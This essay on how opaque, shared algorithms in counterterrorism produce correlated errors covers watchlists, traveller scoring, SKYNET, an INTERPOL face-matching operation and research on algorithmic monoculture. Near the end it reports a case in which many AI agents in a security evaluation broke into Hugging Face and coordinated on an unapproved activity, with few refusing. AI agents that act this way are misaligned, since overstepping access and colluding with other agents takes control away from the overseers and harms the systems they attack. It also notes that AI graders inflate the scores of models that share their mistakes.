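# Systemic risks from reliance on opaque algorithms in counterterrorism

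## What counterterrorism algorithms do and why they are opaque

Counterterrorism is largely a search for a few people among very many before they act. *The Ghost in the Machine*, an article in the library of the extremism research network VOX-Pol, describes how security agencies added advanced analytics, machine learning and artificial intelligence to that search after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An algorithm here is any computer procedure that takes in data about people or events and returns a match, a score or a label. Some algorithms follow written rules, such as comparing a surname and birth date with the entries on a list. Others use machine learning, in which engineers give a program past examples instead of writing rules, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples.

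An algorithm is opaque when its users, its overseers or the people it affects cannot check why it produced a given output. The cause may be secrecy, complexity or both. The risk becomes systemic when a border agency, an airline and a police force all depend on the same opaque system, because a single mistake then affects all of them and none is well placed to notice it.

### The main uses

The simplest use is watchlist matching, in which an algorithm compares a traveller's name, date of birth and sometimes passport number or fingerprints with a government's list of known or suspected terrorists. According to *Information Technology* (2003), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, consular officers check visa applicants, border inspectors check people arriving by air or sea, and airline staff check passengers leaving by plane.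 When there is a match, the officer contacts the FBI or a similar agency, and officials then decide whether to admit the person and how closely to monitor them.

Traveller risk scoring is meant to catch people who are not already on a watchlist. Airlines give governments the passenger name record (PNR) for each booking, which includes details such as the route, the dates and the means of payment. Software assesses the record using a set of criteria or a statistical model and returns a flag or a score. A border officer then decides whether to question the traveller. *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (McKendrick, 2019), a research paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, described such scoring as already routine.

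Communications data come in much larger volumes. The usual input is metadata, which shows which phone contacted which, when and from where, but not what was said. McKendrick's example is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program revealed by leaked documents. It reportedly took metadata from 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan and picked out those whose usage resembled that of a small group of known terrorist couriers. It produced a shorter list of people who might deserve an analyst's attention.

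Technology companies run their own classifiers over posts and accounts and act on the output themselves, usually by closing the account. Even when the classifier is accurate, this can leave the security services unaware of evidence the account contains. Before the murder of the British soldier Lee Rigby in May 2013, a social media platform that used AI, among other means, to find terrorist accounts had closed eleven accounts linked to one of the killers. The security services had not seen an exchange in one of those accounts that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee later described as the single piece of evidence that could have prevented the attack.

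INTERPOL, the international police organisation, runs a face-matching system that compares the patterns, shapes and proportions of a face in a photograph with images from most of its member countries, according to INTERPOL's *Facial Recognition*. The system produces a possible identity. INTERPOL's *Identifying terrorist suspects* explains that the people who act on it include frontline officers trying to detect members of terrorist groups, some of whom travel under false names.

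Banks must by law report suspicious transactions, and McKendrick credits that duty with spurring the use of AI in the financial sector. The algorithms screen payments and produce alerts, and a bank's compliance staff decide which alerts to pass to the authorities.

Decision-support systems, which recommend an action and leave the formal decision to a person, are the counterterrorism algorithms most closely tied to the use of force. They are in demand because the United States has collected far more data relevant to terrorism than analysts could read, petabytes over twenty years according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Data, AI, and the Future of U.S. Counterterrorism*. *The Double Black Box*, by the law professor Ashley Deeks in Just Security, describes computer-vision tools that the US Defense Department uses to search thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and,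 ultimately, for potential targets. *Construct validity in automated counterterrorism analysis* notes that the Israeli military uses a system named Lavender to identify alleged Hamas operatives, both to gather intelligence on them and to coordinate air strikes.

### Operation Shams II

At an operation in Tunis from 1 to 5 June 2026, 28 officers and experts from eleven countries extracted 108,076 facial images from material that jihadist groups had published. AI agents (programs that carry out a chain of steps without a person directing each one) and AI-written scripts removed duplicates and checked image quality. That left 6,362 images, about 6 per cent, for INTERPOL's face-matching system. Trained officers and analysts reviewed and verified the AI output, according to INTERPOL's *Counter-terrorism operation leverages artificial intelligence to identify 126 terrorism suspects* (2026). INTERPOL's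 bureau in Baghdad added hundreds more images from a dataset on terrorism suspects.

The Tunis newspaper La Presse, in an article republished as allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026), reported that several thousand images still awaited processing in September. The 126 are therefore a running total, and their share of the 6,362, about 2 per cent, is not a success rate. La Presse also reported that some leads had already entered judicial proceedings, including a case concerning two men in detention. According to the same article, the participants traced cryptocurrency payments, which led to three urgent requests to a virtual-asset company for customer data.

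INTERPOL describes the 126 in its headline as terrorism suspects, while La Presse wrote of foreign terrorist fighters. A match attaches a name to a face but doesn't establish what the person did, and people can easily apply the stronger label to anyone who is matched.

An officer reviewing the matches from such a pipeline can catch a wrong one by comparing the two photographs, but will miss any face that the quality filter dropped unless someone also samples the 101,714 images that never reached the matcher. INTERPOL is adding the data to its own databases, so police outside Tunisia may rely on an accepted match without seeing the picture behind it.

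### Errors, single and shared

A false positive is a harmless person or object that a system flags as a threat, such as a schoolteacher whose face the software matches to a fighter's. A miss is a real threat that the system fails to flag, such as a fighter whose blurred picture the filter threw away. Engineers can usually reduce one type of error by changing the score at which the system raises a flag, but doing so increases the other.

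The number of false positives depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real threats among everyone screened. Suppose ten travellers in a million are plotting an attack. A test that wrongly flags one harmless traveller in a thousand will produce about a thousand false positives and at most ten correct alarms. Broad profiles do no better. McKendrick calculated from British data that fewer than three in ten thousand male converts to Islam had a terrorism conviction, and that more than 90 per cent of convicted terrorists came from outside that group. An agency that watched all male converts would therefore burden thousands of harmless men and miss most terrorists.

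A correlated failure occurs when several systems or institutions err together more often than they would if their errors were independent, as when two agencies use the same face-matching software and both admit the same impostor. A brittle institution works well in expected conditions but fails abruptly, and recovers slowly, when a system it depends on is wrong or unavailable. For example, a border post might process travellers quickly until its database goes down, then have to close because no officer on the shift has ever done the checks by hand.

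### Secrecy, trade secrets and unreadable models

Opacity has three distinct sources, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

Official secrecy can make even a simple algorithm opaque to outsiders. Governments classify the lists, the criteria and sometimes the existence of a program because a terrorist who knew the rules could avoid them. A programmer inside the agency might be able to explain a name match in a minute, but a traveller stopped because of it cannot check the reason.

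Commercial secrecy can prevent an agency from knowing how its own systems work. McKendrick writes that police forces and border agencies often outsource their predictive tools to software companies. INTERPOL's face-matching system runs on an application from the biometrics company IDEMIA. Suppliers have a business interest in keeping their code and training data secret, which leaves the buyer to judge a product by its outputs and whatever tests the supplier chose to run. Such testing can be limited. McKendrick cites a 2013 review of risk-assessment instruments in US correctional agencies, which found that in most cases only one or two American studies had examined whether an instrument's predictions were accurate, and that the instrument's developers had frequently done those studies themselves.

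Models that people cannot interpret would remain opaque even after full disclosure. A judge with full security clearance and a complete copy of the software would see a mass of numbers, and could not tell from them why one passenger scored high and the next one low. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this problem in 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about the EU's passenger name record (PNR) directive, which lets authorities compare PNR data with "pre-determined" criteria. The court held that "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review (*A Directive altered beyond recognition*). It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program arrived at a match. This affects the right to effective judicial protection, because a person can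 hardly contest a match if nobody can state the reason for it (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court's wording applies less clearly to models that engineers train once and then freeze than to systems that keep changing themselves, but unexplained matches are just as much a concern with frozen models.

Deeks uses the phrase "double black box" to describe a secret institution's use of an opaque AI system. The outer box is classified national security decision-making, which Congress oversees with few staff and limited expertise, and on which the courts largely defer to the executive. The inner box is the AI system, whose internal processes users and even programmers generally cannot follow. In an ordinary secret decision, somebody knows why it was made, and a congressional committee or an inspector general can in principle summon that person and ask. When the decision relies on an AI system, that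 person may not know the reasons. Deeks argues that this makes it harder to tell whether the use of a tool was lawful, judge whether its recommendation was good, and settle who answers for a serious error. She worries that secrecy breeds sloppiness and groupthink, which outsiders would normally help to correct, but she does not accuse officials of bad faith. Her Just Security article is an argument about how American institutions work and does not count actual failures.

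### The case for the systems

Agencies accept opacity because they expect something in return. McKendrick gives the fullest version of this argument. Surveillance has become so cheap that money no longer limits how many people a state can watch. Accurate predictions of who is worth watching can limit it instead, since they would let an agency leave everyone else alone. On this view, a machine that scans data and promptly deletes most of it intrudes less than the usual practice of storing everything in case an analyst wants it later. She also thinks that prediction might reduce human bias. An evaluator can measure how many real cases a model finds, how many false alarms it raises and whether it treats one group worse than another, but few people have ever tested an officer's hunches this way.

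In support, McKendrick cites an experimental algorithm that had identified the 2017 Manchester suicide bomber as someone who merited closer investigation before he carried out the attack. This is suggestive, but one correct identification means little unless we know how many other people the same method flagged. McKendrick says that the examples in her paper hint at possibilities but fall short of a proof of concept. She also sets conditions, above all that a prediction should only prompt human attention and never count as proof.

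The argument about intrusion is weakened by the fact that the machine must first process everybody's data. Whether that trade-off is fair depends on how well the prediction works. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a search for "sleeper cells" that selected people by traits such as religion and checked them against other databases. It did so because the search covered people under no suspicion when no specific threat existed. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also predicts that AI will strengthen states against terrorists, often at substantial risk to privacy and civil liberties.

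*The Ghost in the Machine*, which discusses the arrival of generative AI, calls fears of machines escaping human control "currently unfounded" and says that anyone who holds them must weigh them against the lives that better counterterrorism could save. It gives more weight to whether decision-makers understand the systems' output. That understanding matters whether or not the fears are justified, because an error in a list of names, which has no autonomy, can still stop the wrong person at every airport in a country. Decision-makers do not gain it automatically. *The (Non) Deus-Ex Machina* (2021), a study of machine learning against domestic terrorism in the United States, found that developers often sidelined terrorism experts when they built and introduced the tools, and that expectations in public debate exceeded what was technically possible.

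The strongest practical argument comes from what happened without a shared system. Some of the September 11 hijackers had been on certain US government watchlists, but the agencies concerned had not shared the information with other agencies or with local police, according to Senator Grassley's office, in *GAO Report on Watch lists*. The fragmentation outlasted the attacks. In April 2003 GAO counted nine federal agencies with twelve separate watchlists between them. Two of the nine had no policy on sharing at all. The twelve systems ran on three types of operating system, and seven of them, including the No-Fly List, had no connection to any network outside their own agency or department. Staff copied records from TIPOFF, one of these lists, onto a diskette to update an immigration list, and from there the data went on to the system that border inspectors used. (GAO's figures come from a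 questionnaire, and it did not check the answers independently.)

GAO recommended that the government consolidate the lists, a change that could speed up access, reduce duplication and make the data more consistent. In 2004 the government created a single Terrorist Screening Database, which GAO later described as the master repository for terrorism screening by federal agencies. By the time GAO published *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2007), the FBI's Terrorist Screening Center was maintaining the list and sending records from it to screening agencies.

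The twelve old lists overlapped, and a wrong entry in TIPOFF could spread to others by diskette, so they were hardly independent checks. But such an entry spread slowly, and some lists never received it. The new database is a common component, meaning a database, model, supplier or rule set on which several apparently separate checks depend. An entry, whether correct or mistaken, now reaches the consulate, the airline and the border post at the same time.

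## How shared algorithms produce shared errors: theory and measurements

A second check protects against the mistakes of the first only if the two fail on different people. How much protection it gives depends on the correlation between their errors, r, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the two checks always fail together. If each check misses a threat with probability p, then both miss it with probability

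p² + r·p(1 − p).

If two checks each miss a threat with probability p and their errors have correlation r, both miss it with probability p² + r·p(1 − p). The first term is the rate at which independent checks would both fail, and the second is what the correlation adds. (This follows from the definition of correlation, in which r is the joint miss rate minus p², divided by the variance of a single check's errors, p(1 − p).) With p = 0.1, both checks miss 1 per cent of threats when r = 0, 5.5 per cent when r = 0.5, and 10 per cent when r = 1, the same as one check alone. At r = 0.5, an agency that bought a second check expecting to cut misses tenfold would cut them by less than half.

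The correlation changes who bears the false positives. Suppose ten agencies each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of harmless people. The table shows what happens to a million harmless people who deal with all ten, first when the agencies err independently and then when all ten use one list.

| Wrongly refused by | Independent errors | One shared list |
|---|---|---|
| No agency | 598,737 | 950,000 |
| One agency | 315,125 | 0 |
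| Two to nine agencies | 86,138 | 0 |
| All ten agencies | fewer than 1 | 50,000 |
| Total refusals | 500,000 | 500,000 |

Both columns average half a refusal per person, but under the shared list all the refusals fall on the same 50,000 people. When agencies decide independently, someone refused by one can usually turn to another, and acceptance by the other nine is evidence that the refusal was a mistake. Under the shared list, the ten refusals look like separate findings even though they all repeat the same one. An error of this kind affected Rahinah Ibrahim, a doctoral student whom an FBI agent put on the US No Fly List by filling in a form wrongly.

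With independent errors, however, about 401,000 people in the table suffer at least one wrongful refusal, eight times as many as under the shared list. This matters when a person needs every agency's approval. A traveller who must get a visa, board a plane and pass the border faces three checks in a row. If each check wrongly stops 5 per cent of harmless travellers, independent errors would stop 14 per cent of them overall, while one shared error would stop only 5 per cent. Independent checks in a row therefore catch more threats but also stop more harmless people. An agency that consolidates its lists stops fewer harmless people but misses more threats, often without knowing the value of r.

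### When a more accurate algorithm makes joint decisions worse

These examples compare checks of equal accuracy, but agencies adopt a shared algorithm because they expect it to be more accurate than what they had. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that greater accuracy does not always make up for the lost independence. An algorithmic monoculture is a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built from the same parts. Earlier warnings compared it to planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out, but in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model the harm can occur without any such shock.

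The model is about hiring. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for every firm, but no firm can see it. Each firm instead uses an imperfect ranking from either its own human evaluator or an algorithm. Human evaluators at different firms err independently. The algorithm is more accurate than any one evaluator, but it comes from a single vendor, so every firm that uses it gets the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate still available on its ranking.

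Kleinberg and Raghavan proved their result for two firms under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either ranking is worth more, on average, than the second candidate on the same ranking. Second, the firm that chooses second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a higher level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does best by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. At that level, the two hires together are still worse than if both firms had relied on people.

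A counterterrorism example with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Two police units are looking at the same three suspects, one of whom is plotting an attack, and each unit has the staff to investigate one person. The two harmless suspects look equally suspicious. A unit's own analysts rank the plotter first in 50 per cent of cases, second in 30 per cent and third in 20 per cent. The software ranks the plotter first in 60 per cent of cases, second in 20 per cent and third in 20 per cent, so a unit working alone would do better to use the software.

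Take 1,000 such cases. If both units use the software, the unit that chooses first catches 600 plotters and the other, taking the second name on the same ranking, catches 200 more, for a total of 800. If both rely on their own analysts, the first unit catches only 500. In the other 500 cases, it has chosen a harmless suspect. The second unit's analysts, who ranked the suspects separately, now have the plotter at the top of their remaining list 65 per cent of the time, because they ranked him first in 50 per cent of cases and second in 30 per cent, and in half of that 30 per cent the suspect above him has already been chosen. That adds 325, for a total of 825. The less accurate method catches 25 more plotters because the second unit assesses the evidence independently, whereas the software's errors affect both units.

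Neither unit has a reason to give up the software. If its partner uses the software, a unit catches 400 plotters with the software and 380 with its analysts, averaged over going first and going second. If its partner uses analysts, the figures are 475 and about 413. Each unit's own performance record therefore favours the software, and neither unit's records would show that together they catch 25 fewer plotters when both use the software than when both use analysts.

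The loss is usually small. In one case computed by Kleinberg and Raghavan, with three firms and four candidates, each firm got an average value of 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 with separate evaluators. In another, the loss was about 4 per cent. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. Under another, with fifteen candidates, the second firm can do better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later showed that in a more general version of the model, with any number of firms and sources of advice, self-interested choices can at worst halve the total value of the people hired.

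That ceiling assumes that, for any two candidates, a source of advice is more likely to put them in the right order than in the wrong one. If sources violate this assumption badly enough, the same paper shows, the loss has no limit. Job applicants who polish their résumés rarely reverse a ranking, but a terrorist who works to look more ordinary than an ordinary traveller is trying to do that. The ceiling is therefore least secure against the most capable opponents.

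The model also assumes that a candidate hired by one firm is unavailable to the others. This assumption roughly fits understaffed investigators but not border posts, because turning away one traveller does not use up a place that another could have had.

### Shared parts

Two agencies can buy different products that contain the same components. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems built from the same components, such as training data or an underlying model, will tend to fail the same individuals. To test it, they divided the observed rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means that shared failures are no more common than chance would produce. The two checks described above score 5.5, because 5.5 per cent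 of threats get past both, compared with the 1 per cent expected if the checks failed independently.

Their first experiments tested the effect of sharing training data. They used census and loan records to train models to predict, for example, whether someone has health insurance or is a good credit risk. In one condition all the models learned from the same sample of people, and in the other each learned from a separate sample drawn from the same population. Across three datasets and four types of model, sharing a sample generally increased the number of people whom every model got wrong, with some exceptions. The error rates of the individual models were nearly identical in the two conditions, so an auditor who tested each system on its own would have seen little difference. The excess of shared errors was also larger when measured for individuals than for racial groups, so comparing group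 averages, the usual test for bias, could miss it.

The experiments on shared models gave more mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues adapted CLIP, a general-purpose image model, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Contrary to their prediction, models trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs failed together more than models that shared CLIP. They suspect that CLIP's much broader training prevented the adapted models from picking up the quirks of one small dataset. In the language experiments, the method that left the shared model unchanged produced the most joint failure, as predicted, but a method that left 99.92 per cent of it unchanged produced no more joint failure than one that altered every part. Counting shared parts is therefore a poor way to estimate r.

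*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) formally analyses how models trained on the same data can fail together on rare cases. If a group makes up a fraction p of the population, a random sample of n people contains none of its members with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group that makes up one in a thousand people and a sample of 1,000, that probability is 37 per cent. Models trained on a sample that misses the group have no examples of it, so all of them may misjudge its members while remaining accurate overall. Retraining them on the same sample with different random settings does not help, because the sample still contains no members of the group. A larger sample does help. With 3,000 people, the probability falls to 5 per cent. Counterterrorism is prone to this problem because there are few known attackers to learn from, and an attacker who resembles none of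 them is the rare case.

### The defence of a single algorithm

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the case against monoculture is weaker than most of its critics suppose. Raghavan's view carries some weight because he co-wrote the 2021 model. They mainly dispute the claim that a shared algorithm shuts more people out. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. Under a shared algorithm, once the first employer hires the top-ranked applicant, the runner-up is at the top of the next employer's list, so rejection by the first employer does not mean rejection by all.

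This argument holds for jobs and for any screening with a fixed capacity, since a team that can search 200 passengers a day will search 200 under any algorithm. It does not hold for a watchlist, which has no quota. Hedden and Raghavan concede the general point that when each decision-maker accepts everyone above a fixed threshold, people have a better chance under several algorithms than under one. They make the same concession about film awards, where nothing stops every jury from choosing the same actor. They leave criminal justice to later work. Their strongest argument therefore does not apply to the 50,000 people whom all ten agencies refuse.

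They also point out that discrimination is easier to find and correct when every outcome follows from one ranking than when it arises from many interacting rankings. A common system has this advantage only if somebody can examine it. An agency that relies on an opaque algorithm takes on the concentrated error and may never get the benefit.

Hedden and Raghavan also defend shared systems on the grounds that they can pool information. Several independent rankings contain more information than one, which is why they can outperform a shared ranking in the 2021 model, but a single system that pools them can do better still. Hedden and Raghavan simulated markets with 1,000 candidates and compared an ordinary shared ranking, separate rankings for each firm, and a shared ranking made by averaging the separate ones. The average performed best, the separate rankings were a close second, and the ordinary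 shared ranking came last. The United States consolidated its watchlists after 2001 for the same reason. But the comparison with watchlists holds only if the pooled system weighs its sources against one another. If one agency's nomination is enough to add a name, the common list accumulates every agency's suspicions without averaging out their errors.

Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously an objection they developed themselves. Suppose people choose repeatedly between two options of unknown quality and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, they stop trying it and never discover their error. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, this failure is more likely when everyone shares one record than when separate groups keep their own, because each group has its own chance of discovering which option is better. They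 add that a little deliberate experimenting largely solves the problem, and that most large internet platforms already experiment. By contrast, a screening agency that searches only the people its system flags collects no results on anyone else, so the system's misses never enter the record from which it learns.

### What the measurements show

These studies used exam questions, résumés, census records and public forecasting contests, where researchers can give many systems the same items and know the right answers. None used counterterrorism data. To measure shared errors in watchlists or traveller-scoring programs, researchers would need several agencies' outputs on the same people and the truth about each person, including the threats that everyone missed. The existing measurements can still show whether systems from different makers err independently, as a buyer might assume.

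Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, ran the largest of these tests, on more than 350 models. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, with 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm, and 349 models and 12,032 questions from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two good models will agree whenever both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. The average was 60 per cent on Helm, compared with 33 per cent if models picked randomly among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random picking.

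When two models both answered a question wrongly, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although neither firm had announced a connection between the models. A buyer who chose those two for variety would have had almost none, and could have discovered this only by comparing their errors.

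They then simulated hiring with real résumés, with each of 20 firms interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently at random, about three applicants in a thousand would have got no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a pool of 20, about 20 per cent got none. Part of that gap is legitimate, because some applicants were unsuitable for the job. However, firms hired the best people when they all used the latest models, which were more accurate but also more alike. Accuracy and independence both matter, but accuracy mattered more in this simulation.

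Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade weaker models overrated them, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. An agency that used one AI system to audit another could get an inflated score for the same reason.

How much of this is monoculture depends on how one defines independence. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both leaderboards with one change, accounting for differences in question difficulty. On Helm, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

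Two checks that share no component can still make correlated errors because some threats are harder to spot than others. Suppose that a fifth of all threats are hard to spot, and that each check misses half of those but catches all the easy ones. Each check then misses 10 per cent of all threats. If their errors were independent across all threats, both would miss the same threat 1 per cent of the time. But even if they err independently on the hard cases, both miss 5 per cent of all threats, five times as many. The correlation between their errors is 0.44.

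Jo and colleagues do not conclude that monoculture is an illusion. In a second test, they compared only OpenAI's models and found almost no excess correlation, though these models very probably have much in common. Their method counts a question as hard when every model in the sample gets it wrong, so the shared weakness appeared only when they added other companies' models to the comparison. They also proved that a flexible enough definition of independence can account for any pattern of agreement. In the Hugging Face data, some common structure remained after their checks, and it matched the models' developers more closely than the subjects the models were good at.

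If a bomber gets past two checks, the outcome for the public is the same whether the checks shared a supplier or he was hard to spot. The value of r is also the same. The cause matters to whoever has to fix the problem, because changing suppliers would remove only the part of the correlation that comes from sharing one. An agency that tests only near-identical systems could also find no excess correlation and be wrongly reassured.

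Having different makers, or even giving different answers, is weak evidence that two systems will fail independently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked 38 models the same open-ended questions and measured how similar their responses were in meaning and in underlying structure. They measured structural similarity by testing whether a compression program could shrink two responses further together than separately. They then checked which pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of test questions. Pairs that differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets, though the average correlation was a modest −0.22. Once they held structure constant, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared wrong answers. A reviewer therefore learns little about whether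 two systems would fail together from seeing that their reports make different points.

### Forecasting, and whether errors spread to people

Forecasting is closer to intelligence work than answering exam questions is, because it requires judgements about future events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. For each question he subtracted the outcome (1 or 0) from each model's forecast and compared the errors. The average correlation between models was 0.77. For human forecasters he cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. Companies have since replaced the models he tested several times.

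As a rule of thumb, n forecasters whose errors have correlation r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. With r at 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro puts the figure at about 1.3). *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of one model, with an error correlation of about 0.68, forecast like 1.4 independent forecasters. The copies were right 67.6 per cent of the time when they traded against each other in a simulated market, no better than one copy working alone, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time.

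Spiro's error correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are, because measuring all forecasts on a question against the same outcome itself makes their errors correlate. For example, two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no sources or ideas. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27 per cent as suspicious, but excluding them barely changed the correlation, which was 0.78.

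Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth, as forecasts do when news comes in. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining shift towards the models was small and could easily have been chance. The study could not settle the matter, because it had only a 23 per cent probability of detecting an effect of the size it observed. Spiro estimates that a proper test would need about 500 questions. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their joint forecasts were far more accurate than those of any of the three models, so the result may not apply to a tired officer with a queue of alerts.

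Spiro also compared which subjects people and models were overoptimistic about. The human pattern before ChatGPT closely resembled the models' pattern, with a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the models learned their biases from human writing. This is weak evidence at most, because the comparison covered only five subject areas. If the suggestion is right, a person who reviews a model's output may be inclined towards the same mistake before seeing it, and the r between human and machine is above zero even when the reviewer is conscientious.

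### Tight coupling and too many safeguards

How far the damage from a joint error spreads before anyone can stop it depends on the organisation around the algorithm, and can't be inferred from the error's probability. The standard account is the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow classified technologies by two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its operators neither expect nor see. It is tightly coupled if each step triggers the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will have a serious accident sooner or later, however careful its staff are.

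The old American watchlists were complex but loosely coupled, since slow copying by diskette gave people a chance to notice a bad entry before it spread. The central list removed most of that slack. Perrow also identified a dilemma for systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Their complexity requires people on the spot who can use their judgement, because only they see the odd case, but their tight coupling requires central control and strict procedure, because there is no time for discussion. An officer who can see that a passenger is plainly the wrong man may have neither the record behind the match nor the power to correct it.

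Perrow's theory is hard to test, since a complex system may have avoided accidents so far only by luck. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and found that constant training, frank reporting of errors and overlapping checks kept very hazardous operations remarkably safe. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views with the history of American nuclear weapons. He found more near-accidents than the official safety record suggested, and largely sided with Perrow.

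Sagan later argued in a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, "The Problem of Redundancy Problem", that adding guards can make a site less secure. A new safeguard may introduce a way for everything to fail at once. In 1966, a metal plate added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as an extra precaution came loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt. People may also be less careful when they know that someone else is checking. Managers who feel well protected may take greater risks, such as running the system faster.

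By the formula for joint misses, two checks with correlated errors can miss more threats than one careful check if each relaxes a little because of the other. Suppose a single careful check misses 10 per cent of threats and the agency adds a second. If their errors are independent, each check's miss rate would have to rise above 32 per cent before the pair did worse than the one careful check. If r is 0.5, a rise to just over 17 per cent is enough. Opacity makes this outcome more likely, because staff who cannot see that two systems draw on the same data will trust them as though they were independent.

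Tieman and Markou cite a recent case in which having many agents gave no protection. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, hundreds of them coordinated on an activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. Each agent could in principle have restrained the others, but they were too much alike.

### Rules that an adversary can predict

Terrorists choose whom to send and when, whereas the discussion so far has treated p as fixed, as if threats arrived at random. If they can predict what a screening rule will pass, they can choose accordingly, and the miss rate may be far higher than in any test on ordinary data. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a milder form of this problem in hiring, where candidates gain most from pleasing an evaluator without becoming better candidates when there is only one evaluator. Terrorists similarly have more reason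 to learn a rule that many agencies share, because what they learn about it applies to all of those agencies.

Random checks set a minimum chance of detection. If staff examine one passenger in twenty at random, whatever the algorithm recommends, even someone who knows the algorithm faces at least a 5 per cent chance of being examined. Adding some random checks can improve security even when the algorithm directs most of the effort well. Secrecy is a poor substitute because it protects an algorithm only while the algorithm remains secret.

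Using a different algorithm at each agency helps if the same person has to get past several of them. It helps less if the agencies guard alternative routes, because an adversary then has to get past only the weakest algorithm, and variety may guarantee that one of them is weak. Hedden and Raghavan note the equivalent in hiring, where an applicant can choose one firm and tailor everything to its algorithm.

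Random checks take staff away from better leads and fall almost entirely on harmless people. But they also provide evidence about people the rule would have cleared, which a system trained on its own alarms never gets. This evidence accumulates slowly where attackers are very rare. With ten plotters among a million travellers, randomly checking one in twenty would mean examining 50,000 people and finding an average of 0.5 plotters. The checks would provide more evidence about false documents and concealed weapons, which are common enough to count.

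## Tests of whether algorithms can identify terrorists

Because attackers are rare, random checks yield evidence slowly, and it is also hard to test a screening algorithm before an agency relies on it. To validate an algorithm, engineers gather data on people whose true status they know, train the algorithm on some of these people's data and have it score the others. They then choose a threshold above which the system flags a person, and calculate the miss rate, m, among the real threats and the false positive rate, f, among the harmless people. In a prospective test, which is more demanding, they score new people, lock the scores away and wait to see who turns out to be a threat.

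Counterterrorism agencies know of few terrorists, so m is based on only a handful of cases. They can seldom prove that anyone is harmless, so they assume that people picked at random are. They also cannot simply wait to see whether people with high scores carry out attacks, because they will question, watch or arrest those people. If no attack follows, agencies cannot tell whether they stopped a plotter or acted against someone harmless.

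Together with the base rate, b, the two error rates determine how likely a flagged person is to be a real threat:

share of flagged people who are real threats = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + f(1 − b)]

The numerator is the share of everyone screened who are real threats and get flagged. The denominator adds the share who are harmless but get flagged. When threats are very rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so most flags are correct only if f is smaller than b(1 − m).

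### SKYNET's seven couriers

Leaked slides about SKYNET, the National Security Agency (NSA) program that searched Pakistani phone metadata, provide the agency's own error rates for this calculation. The slides, dated 5 June 2012 and available in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describe a search for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The NSA computed 80 features of each phone's movements and calls for about 55 million phones that were seen in Pakistan and had not left that country or Afghanistan. Another presentation listed behaviour that interested the analysts, such as taking overnight trips, frequently swapping SIM cards or handsets, and using a phone only to receive calls, according to The Intercept (2015).

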